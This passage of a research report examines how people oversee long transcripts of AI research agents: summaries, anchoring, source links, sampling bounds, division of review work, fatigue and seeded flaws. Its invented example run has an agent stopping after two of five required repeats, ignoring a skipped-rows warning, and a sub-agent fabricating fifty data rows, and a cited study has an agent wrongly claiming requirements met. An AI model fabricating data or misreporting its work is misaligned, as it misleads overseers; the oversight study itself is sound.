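Newer studies also found that AI assistance saved time, though less of it. *AI-Assisted Double-Headed Capsule Endoscopy* covered 242 patients at two British centres and found that reading time fell from 38 minutes to 18, with similar sensitivity and fewer false alarms. In *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, software marked suspected lesions on the video. Two readers found 99% of lesions with the marks and 86% without, and their average time fell from 17.9 minutes to 13.7. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Capsule Endoscopy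 for Obscure Small-Bowel Bleeding*, a systematic review, concludes that the benefit to patients remains uncertain.

### Why reasons are harder to condense than images

The images in a condensed video are original evidence, so an expert can immediately see if the software has mistaken a bubble for a lesion. Researchers can also measure what the software left out by comparing its selection with the full video. The task is well defined because the software in the study by Spada and colleagues looks for ten kinds of abnormality, such as ulcers and polyps. Its makers trained it on 158,235 images.

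A summary statement such as "The agent stopped after two repeats because the results were clear" is a claim about evidence. To check it, a reviewer has to compare several distant passages, none of which contains the flaw on its own. Reviewers also have no agreed list of what bad research decisions look like, and if the agent never ran an important check, there is no passage to select.

Software could treat a transcript more like a video by selecting original passages instead of describing them. If it selected line 1,204 of the tool result, the reviewer could read the warning about skipped rows directly. But it would also have to keep related passages together, such as the instruction to run five repeats and the decision to stop after two.

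### How a summary influences its reader

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a first impression. A reviewer who starts with a summary that calls the experiments "careful" might later read the line "Two are probably enough" in the transcript as good judgement about time. Alessa and colleagues found that a summary can create a misleading first impression, but each participant read either the summary or the original, so their experiment didn't test whether the impression would survive reading the original afterwards.

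Wording alone can also affect what people believe. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), researchers varied the wording of claims, for example by making them more emotional, and people made 2,400 judgements about whether the claims were true. The wording affected how often people accepted false claims, but didn't reliably affect how often they accepted true ones. Knowing the subject didn't seem to help. With the original wording, people accepted 52% of false claims on unfamiliar topics and 66% on the most familiar ones, where they were also much more confident. People rated their own familiarity, so true experts might do better.

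Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's answer too readily, even over one's own correct judgement. *The explanation makes sense* (2026) describes an experiment in which people classified news items, then saw a language model's classification with an explanation and could change their answer. They changed 37 of 186 answers after a detailed explanation and 14 of 186 after a brief one. Some changes corrected mistakes, but others replaced answers that had matched the reference classification. A summary that explains an agent's choice at length may likewise persuade more reviewers than one that only reports the choice, even if the explanation is wrong.

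Reviewers may also check a summary selectively, looking only at the passages it cites or at whatever is easiest to verify. In the last of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants checked sums, or checked that screenshots matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. One participant in an earlier study worried that an agent's citations "will force us to think in the same way". *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a similar problem among 36 people overseeing agents. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they found varied substantially.

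### Whether links and warnings help

That last study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues is also the best evidence here on source links. Twelve new participants judged some of the agent's answers using its standard record and others using an improved version, which added a checklist of requirements and a list of assumptions, with each item linked to the relevant text and screenshots. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages and averages.

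| | Standard record | With linked checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The links did not help people catch more wrong answers, and they made people more confident about the ones they missed. Lower confidence was a useful sign that an accepted answer might be wrong when people used the standard record, but not when they used the linked checklist. If the same happened in transcript review, sending low-confidence grades to a second reviewer would catch fewer mistakes. The finding is tentative because it is based on only 11 wrongly accepted answers in each condition.

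The checklist may have caused some of this false confidence. The researchers based it on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green tick. Participants could also search the web, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the benefit of the links. A reviewer can't repeat six days of research, so links might help more in a long transcript.

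References in a summary help only if reviewers use them. The doctors in the study by Verma and colleagues valued the references but answered most questions from the summary alone. They had to scroll to the bottom to see each source, and one doctor suggested showing it when the reader pointed at a reference.

There is less evidence about warnings. *When AI Disclosure Backfires* describes a large field experiment that labelled some review summaries as AI-generated, labelled some as written by a human editor, and left others unlabelled. It measures the labels' economic consequences, which can't show whether readers judge more accurately. A general warning could make reviewers object more often to sound decisions as well as flawed ones.

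A warning about a specific gap seems more promising. Participants in the study of condensed forms liked seeing what the agent had failed to find, and two used the list of assumptions to spot errors. For the invented run, the warning "This summary does not cover the output of the evaluation script" would point the reviewer to that output.

### An experiment on grading

Researchers could measure directly how much summaries distort grades:

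1. Choose several long runs and list the consequential decisions in each. Include some seeded decisions, whose quality is known because the researchers planted them.
2. Have a panel of experts grade the other decisions independently, using the full record and as much time as they need. They should not see any summary.
3. Randomly assign other experts to the full record, a summary, or the same summary with source links like those in the Transect reports by Pilditch and colleagues.
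4. Ask these experts to report any flaws they notice. Only then show them the list and ask whether each decision is flawed or sound.
5. Compare the groups' verdicts on the same decisions with the reference grades.

The order in step 4 matters because the list would reveal decisions that the summary had omitted. Step 5 has a useful precedent in peer review. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes an experiment at ICML that randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers to a conservative or a permissive policy on using language models. It compared their reviews within the 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group, so differences between papers could not explain the result. The same approach would work for agent decisions, although the experiment did not test summaries.

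The researchers should use summaries from several models, so that the result doesn't depend on one unusually good or bad summary. They should also record whether each summary describes a decision accurately, misdescribes it or omits it. If reviewers make most of their extra mistakes on decisions that the summary omits or misdescribes, a better summary could help. Extra mistakes on accurately described decisions would suggest that reviewers need more detail or are checking less carefully.

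If all reviewers had the same number of hours, the experiment would show which format makes the best use of limited time. It would come closer to showing what a summary loses compared with a careful reading if reviewers had unlimited time.

### What average grades would hide

Suppose readers of the full record flag 7 of 10 flawed decisions and 2 of 10 sound ones, while readers of the summary flag 4 of the flawed decisions and 1 of the sound ones. The summary readers are somewhat worse at telling flawed decisions from sound ones, with a sensitivity (d′) of 1.03 compared with 1.37. They also want much more evidence before objecting, with a criterion (c) of 0.77 compared with 0.16.

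Suppose that there are equal numbers of flawed and sound decisions, and that a flagged decision gets a grade of 4 out of 10 while every other decision gets an 8. The last two rows of the table show other results that would produce the same average grade as the summary group's.

| Readers | Flawed decisions flagged | Sound decisions flagged | d′ | c | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 | 6.2 |
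| Summary | 40% | 10% | 1.03 | 0.77 | 7.0 |
| Summary, stricter criterion only | 44% | 6% | 1.40 | 0.85 | 7.0 |
| Summary, large loss of sensitivity | 30% | 20% | 0.32 | 0.68 | 7.0 |

The average could therefore rise from 6.2 to 7.0 because reviewers recognise flaws as well as before but hesitate to object, or because they can barely recognise flaws. If summary readers flagged 50% of flawed decisions and 40% of sound ones, the average would stay at 6.2, but the grades would barely distinguish the two (d′ = 0.25).

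Ten decisions of each kind would be far too few to separate these possibilities. Each group would need to make about 45 judgements of flawed decisions and 45 of sound ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the change in criterion in the invented results. To have the same chance of detecting the smaller change in sensitivity, each group would need about 570 of each, or 30 reviewers who each judge 19 flawed and 19 sound decisions. These figures are for independent judgements. A real study would need more, because judgements by the same reviewer or about the same decision tend to be alike.

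The expert panel is needed because the full-record group's verdicts can be wrong. In the invented results, that group misses 3 of 10 flawed decisions and objects to 2 of 10 sound ones, and real reviewers of a long transcript would skim and get tired. If their verdicts were treated as correct, any flaw that only the summary readers noticed would count as the summary readers' mistake. In the capsule study, if Spada and colleagues had accepted only the lesions found in the full videos, 128 of the 320 lesions found in the condensed videos would have counted as false alarms, although the expert board confirmed every one of them.

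## How to organise the reading of a long transcript

Nobody appears to have tested a complete procedure for reading a research agent's transcript, but researchers who label shorter agent runs have published their instructions, and researchers in radiology and airport security have tested some of the safeguards. The five steps below combine these instructions and safeguards.

| Step | Reason | Evidence |
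|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the grading questions | Stops the standard from drifting | Common practice, effect untested |
| 2. Locate candidate decisions | Saves careful reading for passages that matter | Used on shorter runs, effect on grades untested |
| 3. Read the original passages before and after each decision | Many flaws show only in comparison with other passages | Proposal |
| 4. Record a provisional grade before opening any summary | Limits anchoring | Tested in radiology, not on transcripts |
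| 5. Check a random sample of unflagged passages | Estimates how much step 2 missed | Standard statistics, untested on transcripts |

Even the common practices have weak support. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that much of what people know about log analysis comes from informal experiments and anecdotes.

### From the questions to a provisional grade

Dubois and colleagues start with a broad question, read some transcripts, and then narrow the question to things they can observe. For the invented run, "Was the work careful?" could become whether the agent followed the instructions it still had, whether the choice was reasonable given what it knew, and whether the choice could have changed the finding. The reviewer should then keep these questions fixed, because anyone who changes their mind on the third day about what counts as a serious flaw has to regrade what they read on the first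 two.

Keeping the task in view also helps. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a labelling tool with a sidebar that shows the agent's task and answer while the reviewer scrolls through the steps. With this sidebar, a reviewer at entry 212 wouldn't need to remember the task's "at least five times" requirement.

Reviewers need a definition of the decisions they are trying to locate. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), reviewers looked for the earliest action, omission or unsupported belief that materially reduced the agent's chance of completing the task. They didn't count harmless exploration as an error. The annotators in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) marked both the step that caused a failure and the step where it first became visible, which can be far apart. In the invented run, the agent ignored the warning about skipped rows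 just after entry 214, but the first visible sign might be an odd total in the finished paper.

The most detailed instructions come from *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of 1,243 failed runs by agents that search for answers to difficult questions. Annotators traced each final answer back through the claims and sources behind it, then read forward to find the first harmful commitment. In the invented run, a reviewer would start with the paper's claim about the second dataset, follow it to the sub-agent's report, and then open the sub-agent's own record, where the fifty made-up rows are.

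Tracing claims backwards won't reveal a good idea that the agent dropped, because the paper makes no claim about it. Reviewers therefore also need to go through the run looking for changes of plan, new settings, error messages and compactions. They can't safely skip any part of it. In *SearchAuditor*, the critical step came at a median of 58% of the way through the run. The median was 40% when the agent had never looked for the key evidence and 84% when it had accepted an answer that broke a stated condition. Those runs averaged only 65,100 tokens and had known right answers, and the annotators discarded any run with several equally important errors, which a research run can easily have.

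After finding a decision, the reviewer should go back and read the instruction it depends on, the last compaction before it and the results the agent had seen. They should judge whether the choice was reasonable before reading on to see how it turned out and whether the agent corrected it. Otherwise a lucky guess may look like good judgement. The *SearchAuditor* annotators could see the correct answer but were instructed not to use it to justify a diagnosis.

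The reviewer next gives a provisional grade. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022) compared radiologists who saw an AI's assessment from the start with radiologists who first made a provisional decision. Deciding first didn't lengthen the task, so this step may add little time. Human reviewers in *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) likewise graded agent runs without seeing a model's verdict, and compared the two afterwards. They spent about 8 to 12 minutes on each run.

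Other teams have a model read the transcript first to save time. In *SearchAuditor*, Claude Opus 4.6 suggested where the errors might be, gave a reason and proposed a label, and annotators could correct or reject any of these. A compromise would be to give reviewers only the locations, such as "Look at entries 205 to 220", which would save most of the searching without suggesting a reason or label.

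### What 60 clean passages can tell a reviewer

The last step checks the passages that nobody flagged. Suppose a reviewer reads 60 of them, chosen at random, and finds no consequential decision. A common approximation for the 95% upper bound on the share that contain one is 3 divided by the sample size:

3 ÷ 60 = 5%.

If 5% of passages contained missed decisions, a sample of 60 would include none of them only 4.6% of the time (0.95^60). Finding none therefore makes a share above 5% unlikely, but about 50 in every 1,000 passages could still contain missed decisions.

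| Passages read, none with a decision | Upper bound | Possible misses per 1,000 | Time at 3 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 50 | 3 hours |
| 150 | 2% | 20 | 7.5 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 10 | 15 hours |

These bounds assume that the reviewer recognises every consequential decision in the sample. If they recognise only 70%, the bound for 60 passages rises to about 7%. The passages should also be of similar length and come from the sub-agents' records as well as the orchestrator's log, since a bound based on the orchestrator's log alone doesn't apply to the rest.

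Random samples often miss rare events. If 3 of 1,000 unflagged passages contain a fatal mistake, a random sample of 60 will miss all three 83% of the time. A larger sample would miss fewer but take longer to read. Targeted searches, such as checking every change the agent made to a sample size or every warning about missing data, are better for finding rare mistakes. The random sample is useful for checking whether those searches overlook a common type of decision. If the sample contains one, the reviewer should work out why the searches missed it, look for similar cases and then draw a new sample.

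Dubois and colleagues also recommend reading more from categories that are rare but important. A reviewer could take half the sample from code and settings, even if these make up only a tenth of the passages. The reviewer then needs to calculate separate bounds for each category, because the combined sample no longer represents the whole run.

### Four ways to divide the work

An orchestrator's record of 1.4 million tokens takes about 75 hours to read at the speed assumed earlier. The table compares four ways to organise the work. The figures for segments assume four readers, and the figures for decisions assume 60 decisions at 45 minutes each.

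| Division | Fatigue | Context | Cost | Distant links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader for the whole run | Highest, with 75 hours for one person | Best, if the reader takes good notes | 75 hours | Possible, but depend on memory |
| Readers assigned to segments | Lower, with about 19 hours each | Weak outside each segment | 75 hours plus handovers | Easily lost at the boundaries |
| Readers assigned to decisions | Lower, and easy to spread out | Good around each decision, weak for the run as a whole | 45 hours plus the search for decisions | Good when someone has identified the related passages |
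| Two independent readers | High for both | Good for both | 150 hours | Two chances to notice each one |

Dividing a long transcript into segments for different reviewers works badly because related passages often end up with different readers. If two related passages are in random places, the chance that both fall in the same quarter of the run is 25%. For three passages it is about 6%. Segments make more sense when sub-agents worked on separate tasks, because each reader can then follow one task from start to finish.

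Assigning readers to decisions seems the best default. One person would still need to read the instructions, plans, compactions and final paper, and keep a list of rules and results for the other readers to consult. This is a proposal, and whether it works depends heavily on how well that person finds the decisions.

A second independent reader is most useful for catching lapses. If two readers each miss 30% of the flaws, and their misses are unrelated, together they will miss 9%. But misses often overlap. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites earlier experiments in which a second searcher tended to miss the same rare targets as the first. If the second reader misses 70% of the flaws that the first one missed, the pair will miss 21%. Choosing readers with different expertise might reduce the overlap. For the TabPFN run, a statistician and a software engineer would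 probably miss different flaws.

Research teams differ in how much they use second readers. *SearchAuditor* used one annotator per run. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, a second person independently labelled 30% of the runs from three agents, and a third settled disagreements. In 89% to 99% of cases, the two annotators agreed on whether the agent had completed the task, although that is easier to judge than whether a research decision was sound. For a single long run, the equivalent would be to have a second person grade every doubtful decision and a random 30% of the others.

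High agreement can also be misleading. If two readers each object to a random 5% of decisions, they will agree 90.5% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. It is 0 when people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports values of 0.78 to 0.94 for pairs of annotators who read complete runs by coding agents. But both annotators in a pair started from a draft by the same model, so they may sometimes have agreed because they accepted the same mistake.

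### Order, time and coverage

Dubois and colleagues recommend that researchers who check their own scanners rate items in random order, because an item's position can affect its rating. Random order would also help distinguish a reviewer's fatigue from an agent's decline. If reviewers grade decisions from the last day of a run throughout their sessions, harsher grades for that day are less likely to be due to fatigue.

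But a reviewer who reads a run out of order has to rebuild the context each time, and may learn how an experiment ended before grading the decision to start it. A sensible compromise is to keep closely related decisions together in their original order and shuffle the groups. If there are two reviewers, one can read the groups in the opposite order, as in the mammogram trial.

A simple log of the review makes these comparisons possible. For each decision, it should record:

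- the reviewer, the session and the time since the last break
- which original passages the reviewer opened, and for how long
- the provisional grade, the final grade and any summary the reviewer opened in between

*Annotrace* already records whether a person or a model gave each answer, and a model's suggestion can't overwrite a person's.

Coverage is most informative when the log records it for each decision. If the log shows that the reviewer opened all the related passages for 48 of 60 decisions, the next person can see which 12 to check, which they couldn't do if it only showed that the reviewer opened 30% of the transcript. The reviewer may not have read every passage they opened, however. A sudden drop in time per decision is a reason to have someone regrade a few of the faster decisions, but not to discard them, because faster work isn't necessarily worse. The mammogram readers sped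 up without a clear loss of detection.

### Breaks and session limits

The most relevant field evidence on session length comes from airports. European rules limit baggage screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection, after which they rest or change tasks. Airports can measure the effect of longer sessions with threat image projection, in which software inserts pre-recorded images of weapons or bombs into X-rays of real bags, records whether the screener notices, and then reveals the inserted image.

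*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) used this system in its study of the 22 screeners mentioned earlier. They could work for up to 60 minutes, while 19 others kept to about 20. Over four months, the two groups detected 85.5% and 85.7% of the inserted threats. In the longer sessions, screeners spent less time on each image as they went on. Buser and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which detection also declined only when bags came quickly. When screeners checked more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30.

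Scheduled breaks have made little difference to accuracy. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) gave one group a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of a simulated task, while another worked for an hour without stopping. Detection didn't decline in either group, but the people who took breaks felt less distressed. In another experiment, novices did equally well with ten-minute breaks, five-minute breaks or breaks whenever they chose.

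These results suggest that a tight deadline may harm transcript review more than a long session does. On average, the screeners in the 2023 study considered a session of about 32 minutes ideal and found it hard to continue after about 39. But they could stop when they felt tired, so the study can't show what happens to people who have to carry on. Differences between screeners also explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in detection as session time, workload, date and time of day combined, so a single session limit for everyone would be hard to justify.

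Screeners spent less than four seconds on an average image, so they could stop at almost any time without losing their place, but a transcript reviewer who stops halfway through a decision may forget much of the evidence. It makes more sense for reviewers to pause after recording a provisional grade, even if one session lasts 50 minutes and the next 25. None of these studies followed a single task over several days, so they don't show how many hours a week a reviewer can read well.

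### Seeded decisions

Researchers could adapt threat image projection to measure how many flaws a reviewer catches. They would plant a flaw in a copy of a transcript, for example by making an evaluation script skip a third of the data, and adjust the later results to match. They should also plant some sound decisions, so that they can count false alarms as well as misses. Grades for planted decisions must not count towards the agent's score.

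Seeding also changes how people search. Chen and Howe tested this with volunteers who looked for a rotated letter T in noisy images. In the first arrangement, two people examined each image, and 4% of images contained a target. In the second, one person examined each image, and the time saved was used for extra images that all contained a target, which raised the share to 44%. People in the second arrangement took 22.8 seconds to decide that an image had no target, compared with 13.5 seconds in the first. They were also more willing to report a target. In another experiment, with shapes that looked more like tumours, hits and false alarms both rose, and sensitivity stayed about the same. Chen and Howe concluded that they couldn't recommend a clinical trial.

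In two studies, however, short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, improved the sensitivity of cytologists and baggage screeners. Seeds also seem to need to resemble the real targets. In one experiment, frequent water bottles didn't help people find rare guns. By analogy, seeding a transcript with coding errors might not help a reviewer notice that an agent gave up on an idea too early, and it wouldn't measure the reviewer's ability to notice this either.

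Critics can also object that reviewers will recognise the seeds because they look artificial. This happens at airports. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 X-ray images of bags with fake threats inserted. They judged that 34% contained a visible error, such as a gun passing through the heel of a shoe, or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. A screener who learns to spot such errors may get a high score without being good at finding real weapons.

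The problem was much smaller when the software placed the threat inside a bag (8%) than among loose items in a tray (65%). For transcripts, this suggests hiding seeds in busy passages and using real flaws from other runs where possible. Reviewers could also guess afterwards which decisions were seeded. If they guess well, the catch rate is probably too high. The rate could still be used to compare early and late performance, provided that the seeds in both halves are equally easy to recognise and the reviewer misses more than a few of them.

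### Has the reviewer become tired?

Suppose a reviewer catches 9 of 10 seeded flaws early in a session and 6 of 10 late. That looks like a serious decline, but chance could easily produce it. Fisher's exact test takes the total of five misses as given and asks how often they would divide this unevenly if time made no difference. Of the 15,504 ways to choose which 5 of the 20 flaws the reviewer misses, 2,352 put at least four misses in the late half. As many put at least four in the early half, so:

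p = (2,352 + 2,352) ÷ 15,504 = 0.30.

A split this uneven would happen in about 30% of sessions even if the reviewer never got tired, so one session can't establish fatigue. One session can't rule fatigue out either, because a test with ten flaws in each half will often miss a real drop from 90% to 60% in the share of flaws found. Detecting a drop of that size 80% of the time would take about 38 flaws in each half.

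If the same pattern continued over four sessions, the reviewer would catch 36 of 40 early flaws and 24 of 40 late ones, and p would be about 0.004. That would be strong evidence of a decline, but not necessarily of fatigue, since the late flaws might be harder. Some reviewers should therefore see the two sets of flaws in the opposite order. The seeded sound decisions also help to show whether the reviewer's sensitivity fell or only their criterion for flagging a decision changed.
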